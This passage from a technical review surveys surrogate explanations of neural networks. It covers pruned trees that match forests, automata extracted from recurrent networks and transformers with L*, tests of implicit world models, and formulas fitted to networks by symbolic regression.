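Most of those 567 leaves separated inputs that don't occur in the data, such as pregnant men. When the researchers removed every split with no training examples on one side, the average fell to 33 leaves, and accuracy on new examples fell from 80.4% to 80.3%. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training example, but is no longer guaranteed to agree on other inputs. On the breast cancer data, its accuracy was 0.7 points lower than the forest's, so the two must have disagreed on at least 0.7% of new cases.

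Vidal and colleagues also proved that even checking whether a given tree matches a forest on all inputs is NP-hard. Their proof is for forests, but checking a tree against a network is hard for a similar reason. Comparing two single trees is much easier. It only requires checking each pair of leaves, one from each tree, to see whether their regions overlap and their answers differ. Two trees with 100 leaves each need 10,000 checks.

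Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise between agreement on a sample and agreement everywhere. In 2025, Emine and colleagues shrank tree ensembles without changing any prediction, by repeatedly finding an input on which the smaller ensemble disagreed and correcting the disagreement. Yajima and Matsui (2026) require agreement only in a region that resembles the data, and Akkerman and colleagues (2026) further limit it to inputs on which the original ensemble is confident. These restrictions allow smaller ensembles and make the limits of the guarantee explicit.

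## Automata learned by querying networks, from 2018

Finite automata remained the natural surrogates for networks that process sequences, but the grid method of the 1990s did not scale to modern recurrent networks, which can have hundreds or thousands of hidden units. Researchers turned instead to L*, an algorithm from the 1980s that builds an automaton from answers to well-chosen questions.

### How L* learns an automaton

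*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that learns an unknown regular language from a teacher who answers two kinds of question. The learner can ask whether the language contains a given string (a membership query) or whether a complete automaton it proposes is correct (an equivalence query). If the automaton is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

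L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row is labeled with a string and each column with an ending, and each entry records whether the language contains the string followed by the ending. Strings in the upper part of the table become the automaton's states. The lower part holds the same strings extended by one symbol.

For the language of strings with an even number of a's, one column with the empty ending is enough:

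| Part of table | String | In the language? |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | yes |
| Upper | a | no |
| Lower | b | yes |
| Lower | aa | yes |
| Lower | ab | no |

The upper part of the table starts with only the empty string, and the lower part with a and b. The row for a matches no row in the upper part, so a must lead to a new state. L* moves a to the upper part and queries aa and ab. Every lower row now matches an upper one, so L* can read the transitions from the table. For example, aa has the same row as the empty string, so reading an a in the second state leads back to the first. The teacher confirms the resulting two-state automaton after five membership queries and one equivalence query.

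The first automaton L* proposes is often wrong. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) includes a worked example for strings in which the numbers of a's and b's are both even. A table with a single column can't distinguish a from b, because the language contains neither, and the first automaton wrongly rejects bb. When the teacher returns bb as a counterexample, L* adds bb and its prefix b to the upper part of the table. The rows for a and b are still equal, but the language contains aa and not ba, so L* adds the ending a as a new column to separate them.

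L* needs a manageable number of queries. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove that a version of L* needs at most $m$ equivalence queries to learn a language whose smallest automaton has $m$ states. For an alphabet of $k$ symbols, it also needs at most $m^2(1+k)$ membership queries to fill the table, plus about $m \log_2 n$ to process counterexamples of up to $n$ symbols. With ten states, two symbols and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, that is about 400 membership queries. By contrast, Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton for a fixed list of labelled strings is NP-hard.

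### Replacing the equivalence query

A trained network can answer a membership query by classifying the string, but it has no way to answer an equivalence query, which concerns infinitely many strings. For example, the drifting toy network from the 1990s discussion classifies all five strings in the table above correctly, so L* proposes the two-state automaton. The correct answer to the equivalence query would be a counterexample such as abbbbb, which the network wrongly accepts. This would show that a and ab, which L* had treated as one state, behave differently when followed by bbbb, and L* would add a third state.

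One substitute for an equivalence query is to test the proposed automaton on random strings. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compares the two approaches. Random testing can easily miss rare disagreements between the automaton and the network.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the network's hidden states to search for counterexamples more efficiently. Their method, which they presented at a conference in 2018, starts with a single cell that contains every hidden state. It explores the proposed automaton and the cells in parallel, shortest strings first, and notes which state of the automaton goes with each cell. Two kinds of conflict can interrupt it:

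- The network and the automaton classify a string differently. The string is then a counterexample, and L* uses it to correct the automaton.
- Two strings reach the same cell but different states of the automaton. L* proposes only minimal automata, so some ending must lead to acceptance from one state and rejection from the other. The method adds this ending to both strings and queries the network. If the automaton is wrong about either, that string is a counterexample. If it is right about both, the cell is too coarse and the method splits it.

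The method splits a cell by training a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on each side. Each split adds one cell, except the first, which can divide the hidden states along up to ten dimensions so that the search doesn't end too soon.

This search refines the automaton or the partition only when the network's outputs justify it. Every state in the final automaton therefore reflects a difference in the network's behaviour. L* also groups strings by their effect on later outputs, which addresses Kolen's objection to grouping hidden states by distance.

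The search can still miss counterexamples. In the toy network, the hidden states 1.00 (for the empty string) and 0.20 (for a) start in the same cell but correspond to different states of the automaton. The network also treats them differently, so the method splits the cell, for example at 0.60. On the next pass the automaton and the partition agree, and the search ends without trying the counterexample abbbbb. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that such agreement does not guarantee that the automaton matches the network.

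### Speed, size and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on GRUs and LSTMs, two kinds of recurrent network. For each of the seven Tomita grammars, it recovered the correct automaton from a GRU in under two seconds. They also trained nine GRUs on random languages with three symbols and ten states. With a 30-second limit, eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and the other had 155. On average, the automata matched their networks on at least 99.8% of random strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. The grid method didn't finish on these networks within 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

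In a larger set of 54 networks, the process recovered the target language exactly for 36. For one network, it stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton for a five-state language. Judging by the averages for that network's group of three, the automaton matched the network on only about 80% of strings.

The method also found errors in networks that looked perfect. One LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search soon found that it accepted 25.net and 2hs.net, which have no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one the researchers had supplied. However, the extraction failed. After about three minutes, L* produced an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was almost random.

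Another LSTM had learned a language in which the digits 1 to 5 must appear in order among lowercase letters, again with 100% accuracy on the training and test sets. L* proposed the correct automaton within ten seconds. This automaton had perfect fidelity on the test set, because it and the network both classified every test string correctly. But 85 seconds later the search found that the network accepted aca11, whose only digits are 1s. The final automaton describes the network better than the correct one does, matching it on more than 99.9% of sampled strings, but it has 118 states and few people could read it.

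Balanced parentheses are a harder case because no finite automaton can recognise them to unlimited depth. L* proposed automata that were correct up to a certain nesting depth, and each counterexample usually increased that depth by one. In 400 seconds it reached depth 8 on both a GRU and an LSTM. With random sampling it reached only depths 2 and 3. On the GRU, one of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

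### Automata with weights

An ordinary automaton can only accept or reject, so it can't describe a network that outputs the probability of a string. A weighted automaton can. It has a matrix $A_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$, an initial vector $\alpha$ and a final vector $\beta$, and gives the string $\sigma_1 \sigma_2 \dots \sigma_n$ the value

$$f(\sigma_1 \dots \sigma_n) = \alpha^\top A_{\sigma_1} A_{\sigma_2} \cdots A_{\sigma_n}\, \beta$$

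Suppose at every step a network writes $a$ with probability 0.5, writes $b$ with probability 0.25, and stops with probability 0.25. The string $ab$ has probability $0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.25 \approx 0.031$. A weighted automaton with one state can compute this probability, with $\alpha = 1$, $A_a = 0.5$ and $A_b = \beta = 0.25$.

Spectral methods extract such automata from a table of numbers called a Hankel matrix. Like the observation table, it has a row for each string and a column for each ending, but its entries are the network's outputs. In the example, every row is a multiple of the row for the empty string (the row for a is half of it), so the matrix has rank 1. Rank is the number of rows needed to produce all the others by scaling and adding. It equals the smallest number of states such an automaton can have.

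Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, fill in part of this matrix by querying the network. They approximate that part with a lower-rank matrix, from which they calculate the automaton's matrices. The method needs neither the training data nor the network's hidden states. They extracted automata from recurrent networks trained on 48 synthetic and two real datasets, and found that filling in even a fairly small part of the matrix gave close approximations.

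*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) extended L* instead. They used regression to map the network's hidden states to the automaton's vectors, and used this map to decide which strings to test next as possible counterexamples. The extracted automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. On a weighted version of the parentheses language, the automata approximated the network up to a limited depth, much as ordinary automata had done.

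Weighted automata are harder to read than ordinary ones because many states can be active at once and weights can be negative. With 20 states and 10 symbols, the transition matrices contain 4,000 numbers. Replacing a network with such an automaton may save computation without giving a person much of an explanation.

### Transformers

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer processes all the symbols of a string together and has no state to pass along. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) therefore trained a recurrent network to give the same answers as the transformer and to end with a hidden state close to the transformer's final internal representation of the string. They then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network.

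They tested this on BERT, a common type of transformer for classifying text, which they trained on 16 regular languages. On eight languages, the transformer, the recurrent copy and the automaton agreed on every test string. The table shows some of the other eight. About half the strings in each dataset belong to the language, so a random guess would be right 50% of the time.

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Recurrent copy's fidelity to transformer | Automaton's fidelity to transformer |
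|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Nesting up to depth 4 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Tomita 5 (even numbers of 0s and 1s) | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The transformers did not learn the last three languages, and two of the three automata were poor surrogates. For parity, if the automaton matched the transformer on 99.6% of strings and the recurrent copy matched the transformer on 49.9%, the automaton must have disagreed with the copy on about half of them. Since the automaton was extracted from that copy, its high fidelity to the transformer can't be evidence that the method works.

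Where learning failed, the automata had around 30 states, although testing divisibility by 3 requires tracking only three remainders. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformers memorised sequences instead of learning the rule. The extra states could also come from the extraction, since L* tends to produce large automata when the answers are noisy. The researchers call the state transitions a "simulation" and not a true picture of how transformers process a language, so the automata are not evidence about the transformer's internal steps.

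Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, argue that the recurrent copy is unnecessary. They run the transformer on each string separately and use its last activations before the output as the state. The transformer has no step that turns one state into the next, but it can compute the state that a whole string leads to. Their method extracts Moore machines, which are automata that give each state an output label instead of just accept or reject.

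They trained small one-layer transformers on seven languages, three times for each language. They recovered the exact target machine every time for five of the languages. They also recovered it from two of the three parity networks, although these networks made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. Near the end of 100-symbol strings, the machines extracted from the parity networks agreed with them only 49.6% of the time. The search tests short strings first, so it found the right rule before it reached the strings on which the networks made mistakes.

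The machines were more informative about transformers trained only on valid strings. On the language of strings that contain only 1s, these transformers got every tested position wrong near the end of the test strings. The extracted machines had perfect fidelity to them, and the errors could be traced to the lack of a "garbage state", the state that a string enters when nothing can make it valid any more. The training data included no such strings. Adriaensen and Maene point out that sequence accuracy, a common measure, can give a perfect score to a model with this fault.

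### Larger alphabets and state-space models

L* has to try every symbol from every state, which is impractical for very large alphabets and impossible for infinite ones. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid this by learning from recorded runs of the network instead of queries. They learn lattice automata, whose transitions can cover sets of values, such as a range of numbers, instead of single symbols. They compare their algorithm with earlier extraction methods on the Tomita grammars.

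*Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) learns automata directly from known target systems and uses them to initialise state-space models before training. State-space models are sequence models that, like recurrent networks, carry a state from one input to the next. Using automata to initialise networks reverses the usual direction, in which automata are extracted from trained networks. The paper also compares L* with learning from fixed data and with gradient training on the same regular languages. To score a learned automaton, it generates 1,000 traces from the automaton and counts how many the original system accepts. This detects behaviour the automaton wrongly adds but not behaviour it omits.

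### From hidden states to Python code

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) goes a step beyond an automaton by producing a short program. Its method, MIPS, searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies the network's weights without changing what it computes. MIPS clusters the hidden states and tries to interpret them as bits or whole numbers. For example, hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all have the form $1.5k + 0.2$, so they can represent the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS can then write the network's updates as a lookup table and search for a simple formula that reproduces the table.

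In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS represented as two bits. The resulting program uses one bit for the current digit of the sum and the other for the carry, as in addition by hand. The researchers used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS failed on nearly half of the tasks, even though the researchers had already excluded any that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. Some networks' hidden states were too noisy to convert into exact whole numbers. Others, such as those that tracked the most frequent number so far, stored information in continuous values.

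The variables in a MIPS program come from the network's hidden states, which makes mechanistic faithfulness more plausible than for an L* automaton. But the benchmark checked only the programs' outputs. It did not test whether changing the carry bit inside the network would have the same effect as changing it in the program.

### The state machine that a model implies

Researchers can also test whether a model behaves like a known automaton without extracting one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that two strings lead to the same state of a minimal automaton exactly when they allow the same continuations.

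They give an example to show why checking only the next step is not enough. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions. Its failure to track which columns are full shows up only over a long sequence of moves.

Their main experiment used transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The distinction test compares the continuations of routes that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of real differences between the continuations that the model reproduces, and its precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

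| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with noise | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. A simple classifier could also identify the current intersection from the models' activations more than 90% of the time, so the models contained information about the current location but did not use it consistently. The tests count a continuation as allowed only if the model gives each step a probability above 1%, so a small difference in probability can count as an error, although the researchers also tried other cut-offs.

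A separate check suggests that the incoherence is real. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from routes generated by the random-walk model, and it contained streets with impossible directions and nonexistent flyovers. When they instead used routes from the true map, with random errors added at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

Without detours, the model trained on shortest paths completed 99% of its routes, but it completed only 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by another legal one. On the real street map, a driver who makes a detour can always find another way to the destination, so the map is a worse surrogate for these models than their next turns alone might suggest.

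## Formulas fitted to trained networks, from 2019

When a network's inputs and outputs are physical quantities, a formula is often the most natural surrogate. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes formulas as more informative than lists of important inputs, but harder to find. From 2019, researchers used symbolic regression, an older technique for finding formulas that fit data, to look for formulas in trained networks.

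### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for the form of a formula and its constants at the same time. It stores each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. The tree for $x_1 x_2 + 3$ has five nodes: a plus sign, a multiplication sign, $x_1$, $x_2$ and 3. The usual measure of a formula's complexity is the number of nodes in its tree.

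Ordinary training can't do this search, because no sequence of small steps leads from a plus sign to a multiplication sign. Most programs imitate natural selection instead. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes one of them, PySR, which starts with several separate populations of formulas. It repeatedly picks a few formulas at random from one population and usually selects whichever best combines accuracy with simplicity. It then copies that formula and changes, adds or removes a node in the copy, or swaps a branch with another formula. From time to time it simplifies the formulas, tunes their constants and moves some of them between populations.

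PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. Together these formulas make up a trade-off curve, or Pareto front. To pick one, it gives each formula $j$ on the curve the score

$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\log(\text{loss}_j / \text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j - \text{complexity}_{j-1}}$$

and chooses the highest. The score is the proportional drop in error for each extra node. The table shows part of a curve from *SymTorch*, for a network trained on particles that obey an inverse-square law. Here $m_2$ is the mass of the other particle, $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ give its relative position, $r$ is its distance, and $a$ to $d$ are constants.

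| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | $a\,m_2\,\Delta x/r^3 + b$ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | $a\,m_2(\Delta x + \Delta y)/r^3 + b$ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | $m_2(a\,\Delta x + c\,\Delta y)/r^3 + b$ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | $(m_2 + d)(a\,\Delta x + c\,\Delta y)/r^3 + b$ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

PySR selected the 18-node formula, which has the right form. That formula only narrowly beat the 16-node one, so a slightly different sample could have changed the selection.

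In an early use of formulas on black-box models, Alaa and van der Schaar (2019) fitted them without evolutionary search. Their symbolic metamodels are global surrogates built from Meijer G-functions, a family that includes exponentials, logarithms and cosines. Real-valued parameters determine which function each one is. As *Global and Local Interpretation of black-box Machine Learning models* (2021) explains, gradient descent can therefore fit the surrogate using only queries to the black box. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) recommends such methods to people who want a compact formula, because importance scores show which inputs a model relies on but not how it works.

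### Formulas for the parts of a network

Searching directly for a formula becomes impractical when there are many inputs. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues avoided this problem by training a network with separate parts and fitting a formula to each one. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) applied an earlier version of the method to a hanging string and to bodies under gravity.

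They used graph networks, which suit systems of interacting particles. A message function takes the properties of each pair of particles and outputs a list of numbers, called the message. The network adds up the messages each particle receives. A node function then computes the particle's acceleration from this sum and the particle's own properties. Both functions are small dense networks.

After training, the researchers recorded each function's inputs and outputs and fitted a formula to them. They then replaced the functions with these formulas and refitted the constants to the original data. If each function requires a search through a billion formulas, two separate searches cover two billion. A search for both at once would have to cover all $10^{18}$ pairs.

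### Messages and forces

The structure resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which the sum of the forces on a particle determines its acceleration. Cranmer and colleagues therefore expected the messages to correspond to forces. But the network need not use a physicist's coordinates. In two dimensions, a message could be $(2F_x + F_y,\ F_x - F_y)$ instead of $(F_x, F_y)$. Adding the two numbers and dividing by 3 gives $F_x$, and subtracting the second number from $F_x$ gives $F_y$. The same steps work on the sum of several messages, so the node function can still recover the total force.

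More generally, suppose that the network predicts perfectly and, leaving mass aside, that the node function $\phi$ turns the summed messages into the total force. With one neighbour $k$, this means $\phi(e_k) = f_k$, where $e_k$ is the message and $f_k$ the force. With several neighbours, the forces add up, so

$$\phi\Big(\sum_k e_k\Big) = \sum_k f_k = \sum_k \phi(e_k)$$

which makes $\phi$ linear. If a message has as many components as the force, $\phi$ can also be inverted, and each message is a linear transformation of the true force.

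The inversion fails if messages have more components than the force, because many different messages then produce the same acceleration. The researchers therefore compared a standard network, whose messages had 100 components, with two restricted versions. In one, messages had only as many components as there were spatial dimensions. In the other, they had 100, but a penalty on the components' absolute size pushed most to zero. The table shows how well a linear combination of the true forces fit the strongest message components in two dimensions, measured by $R^2$.

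| Force | Standard | Few components | Sparse messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| $1/r$ | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| $1/r^2$ | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Electric charge | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

The restrictions made the messages match the forces almost perfectly, except that sparse messages failed for charged particles. The better match doesn't show up in prediction errors. When Tan, Soubki and Cranmer repeated the experiment on the $1/r$ force, the average error was 0.26 for the standard network and 0.25 for the one with few components.

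### The recovered force laws

For springs, the formula that symbolic regression found for one message component is very nearly

$$(0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y)\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

once a tiny constant is dropped. This is a mixture of the two components of the force from a spring with a natural length of 1. The method also recovered an inverse-square law and a force that switches off at short distances. A variant of the network that adds up energies instead of forces gave the correct form for charged particles.

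The repeat experiment covered four force laws, with two message components for each. The formula had the right form for all eight components when messages had few components, for six when messages were sparse, and for four in the standard network. Some of the formulas counted as right lacked a term or had a small extra constant.

The formulas for the $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ forces left out the mass of the particle the force acts on. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer explain that the network has to predict acceleration, which is force divided by mass, and can do the division in either function. If the message function does it, that particle's mass cancels out, and the formula is correct for acceleration but not for force.

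These formulas are easier to defend as mechanistically faithful than a formula fitted to a whole network, because the messages are intermediate quantities that the network computes, and they correspond to forces. But the formulas only describe how each function's outputs depend on its inputs, not what happens inside its hidden layers. In the repeat experiment, each function had three hidden layers of 300 units.

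### A new formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how dense each halo's surroundings are from the properties of nearby halos. Their data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. The trained network's messages had only one informative component, and the fitted formulas combined into

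$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\,|r_i - r_j|)^{C_7}}$$

where $\hat\delta_i$ is the predicted excess density around halo $i$, $M$ is a halo's mass, $|r_i - r_j|$ is the distance between two halos and the $C$s are constants. Heavier neighbours contribute more, and more distant ones less. The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a simple formula designed by hand.

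The researchers then repeated the whole procedure without the densest 20% of halos, and got a formula of the same form.

| Average error | Graph network | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Halos used in training | 0.0634 | 0.0811 |
| Densest halos, left out of training | 0.142 | 0.0892 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on halos like those in the training data but much more accurate on the new ones. It therefore can't closely describe the network on the new halos, where the gap between the errors means that the two sets of predictions differ by at least 0.053 on average. Someone who used the formula to judge how the network would perform on dense halos would expect an error of about 0.09, but the network's error is 0.142.

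Refitting the constants to the true densities probably contributed to this difference, because the final formula was no longer fitted to the network's outputs. Refitting is appropriate if the formula is meant to describe dark matter, but not if it is meant to explain the network.

### Newton's law from the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the method to real orbits. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The network also had one adjustable number per body, which served as that body's mass. PySR tried more than a hundred million formulas on the learned force, and Newton's law of gravitation scored highest.

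The network's predictions of acceleration were off by about 0.2% at each half-hour step, but the errors accumulated and its orbits drifted after several months. Newton's law gave more accurate orbits even with the masses the network had learned, which were wrong by 9.1% on average. When the researchers put the formula into the network and trained the masses again, this error fell to 1.6%. The error was largest for bodies that have little effect on the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.

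The success depended on physical assumptions the researchers built in. The network's structure enforced Newton's second and third laws, and training on randomly rotated data made it more likely to treat all directions alike. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge this and say the score yields a shortlist of equations for scientists to test, not a uniquely correct one.

Vafa and colleagues, whom *SymTorch* cites, reported a contrasting result in 2025. They fitted formulas to the predictions of transformers trained on planetary motion without such constraints. The transformers predicted accurately, but their predictions implied a force law that was not Newton's and that varied from one sample to another.

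An inexact formula can still be useful if people check its conclusions on the original system. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) describes a way to find inputs that make a machine break a safety rule. The researchers train a network on a few runs of the machine, convert the network to formulas, and use an optimiser to find an input that breaks the rule according to the formulas. They then try that input on the machine. If the machine doesn't break the rule, they add the run to the data and repeat the process. This takes far fewer runs than methods that don't model the machine's behaviour, and every violation it reports has been confirmed on the machine. Failing to find a violation is only weak evidence that the machine always follows the rule, because the formulas may miss the behaviour that would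 break it.

### Formulas inside a working network

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer's SymTorch software makes it easier to put a formula into a network. It records the inputs and outputs of any chosen component, runs PySR on them and replaces the component with the resulting formula. Gradients can pass through the formula, so the rest of the network can continue training and adapt to it.

They tested this on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic. The network received ten mixtures of the three variables as input. A linear layer compressed these to three numbers, a small dense network predicted how those numbers would change, and the result was converted back. The researchers replaced the dense network with formulas and then trained the linear layer further. On the trajectory used for training, the original network's squared error was about 8, compared with 16 for the formulas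 and 13 after the extra training. On 200 trajectories with new starting points, both versions with formulas did much better than the original network, as the dark-matter formula had on new halos.

They also fitted formulas to networks trained on ten data points and penalized during training for violating a known physical equation. For heat spreading along a rod, the result was $\sin(3.144x)\,e^{-1.981t}$, and the true solution is $\sin(\pi x)\,e^{-1.974t}$. For a damped spring, the formula had the right form but a frequency of 19.6 instead of 19.9.

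SymTorch can also produce local surrogates with SLIME, a method Fong and Motani introduced in 2025. SLIME works like LIME but fits a formula instead of a linear model, and it adds real neighbouring examples to the perturbed ones. Across eight datasets, it usually matched the network more closely than LIME did, though LIME's fit was sometimes very poor. At five points in the California housing data, LIME's $R^2$ ranged from −74 to −6.6 and SLIME's from −0.18 to 0.81. SLIME's was below zero at three of the five points, which is worse than always guessing the average. LIME's scores were probably so low partly because its default settings sample more widely than the neighbourhoods used for scoring.

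### Language models

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer tried two experiments on language models. In one, they asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, to do arithmetic and fitted formulas to its answers. For multiplication, PySR chose

$$x_1\left(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin x_0}\right)$$

which is the correct product plus an error term. The correct formula was also on the trade-off curve for multiplication, addition and temperature conversion, but not for counting the 1s in a string of digits. The researchers interpret the extra terms as systematic errors. This may be reading too much into them, because a sine has no obvious role in multiplying whole numbers and could simply fit a few wrong answers.

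In the other experiment, they replaced MLPs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers. Each MLP takes 1,536 numbers per token, far too many for symbolic regression, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to compress the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8. They then replaced each MLP with eight formulas, starting with the layers whose replacement did the least harm. They did not retrain the rest of the model.

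The table shows how much perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, increases from its starting value of 10.79. In the "compression only" condition, the original MLP still runs, but with compressed inputs and outputs. The last column gives the loss recovery calculated from these figures, where the ablation is skipping the MLPs.

| MLPs replaced | Formulas | Compression only | MLPs skipped | Loss recovery |
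|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 21% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 30% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 25% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 34% |

The formulas did better than skipping the MLPs, but they recovered only a fifth to a third of the loss. The loss rose by 0.04 with one MLP replaced and by 1.04 with ten. The researchers attribute the increase more to the compression than to the formulas, which is reasonable for most individual layers but not for the second, where compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raised it by 1,982.

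Replacing seven MLPs made the model 18.7% faster and cut its memory use by the same percentage. The paper states that every version with one to seven replacements lies on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size. Its figures don't support this for five or more replacements. Llama-3.2-1B has a perplexity of 14.21, the same as the version with five replacements and lower than the versions with six or seven. It also runs faster than all three.

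These formulas also explain very little, because their variables are principal components, each a weighted sum of 1,536 activations, and nobody has established what those sums mean.

### Smoothing the teacher first

Ordinary networks often make poor teachers for symbolic regression because their outputs can change sharply between nearby inputs, while a short formula is usually smooth. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, therefore trained smoother teachers. One version minimised

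$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|J_x f(x)\|_F^2\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}$ is the average squared error, $J_x f(x)$ contains the slopes of the network's output with respect to each input, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages steep slopes near the training data. Another version penalised the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch its input, which limits the slopes everywhere.

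Both versions produced better formulas than ordinary teachers on all 20 datasets. On average, the formulas' $R^2$ rose by 0.053 with the slope penalty and by 0.036 with the weight penalty. Three datasets accounted for more than half of the gain from the slope penalty, and the typical improvement was closer to 0.03. The formulas still had an $R^2$ below 0.5 on 14 of the 20 datasets.

Smoothing can make the teacher less accurate. On California house prices, a moderate slope penalty reduced the teacher's $R^2$ from 0.77 to 0.56. This is a large loss for anyone who intends to use the network, though Dhar and colleagues call it small. The smoothed teacher is also a different network from the original, so a formula that matches it closely may not explain a model already in use.

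### Formulas over embeddings

Text and images have too many raw inputs for a short formula. In *From Embeddings to Equations*, Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025) start from embeddings, the lists of 768 to 1,152 numbers that a trained transformer produces for each input. They leave the transformer unchanged and use an evolutionary search to find a formula for each class. The predicted class is the one whose formula gives the highest value.

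The formulas' average F1 score over 30 runs was 0.98 on handwritten digits, 0.95 on the sentiment of film reviews and 0.78 on sorting messages into 20 newsgroups. These scores measure accuracy rather than fidelity, because the search fitted the formulas to the true labels and not to another classifier's outputs.

Some of the formulas are short. The score for one of the ten digits is

$$d_{618} + d_{303} - \frac{d_{12}\,d_{901}}{d_{618} + d_{303} - 1.73}$$

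where $d_{618}$ is the 618th number in the embedding. Anyone can work out the score by hand, but the formula gives no indication of what $d_{618}$ measures in the image. Other formulas are hard to read even as algebra. On the paper's measure of size, which is based on counting nodes, the complete set of formulas scores 867 for digits and 46,881 for matching images to captions.

Khorshidi and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas explain decisions in terms of the embedding, and that tracing the important numbers in it back to words or parts of an image would take further work. The formulas do not explain any of the 149 million to 400 million parameters in the transformer that computes the embedding.

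## Tests of surrogates on new inputs, from 2019

Researchers usually tested surrogates on inputs like those used to build them. On unfamiliar inputs, a surrogate could predict its network's outputs poorly. The dark-matter formula, for example, was much more accurate than its network on dense halos. From 2019, researchers increasingly debated whether surrogates explain networks at all, and they began to test surrogates more systematically on new inputs.

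### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in a journal in 2019, that explanations "must be wrong." A surrogate that matched the network on every input would make the network unnecessary, so a surrogate that people use alongside a network must be wrong on some inputs. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user who can't tell which ones has little reason to trust any of them.

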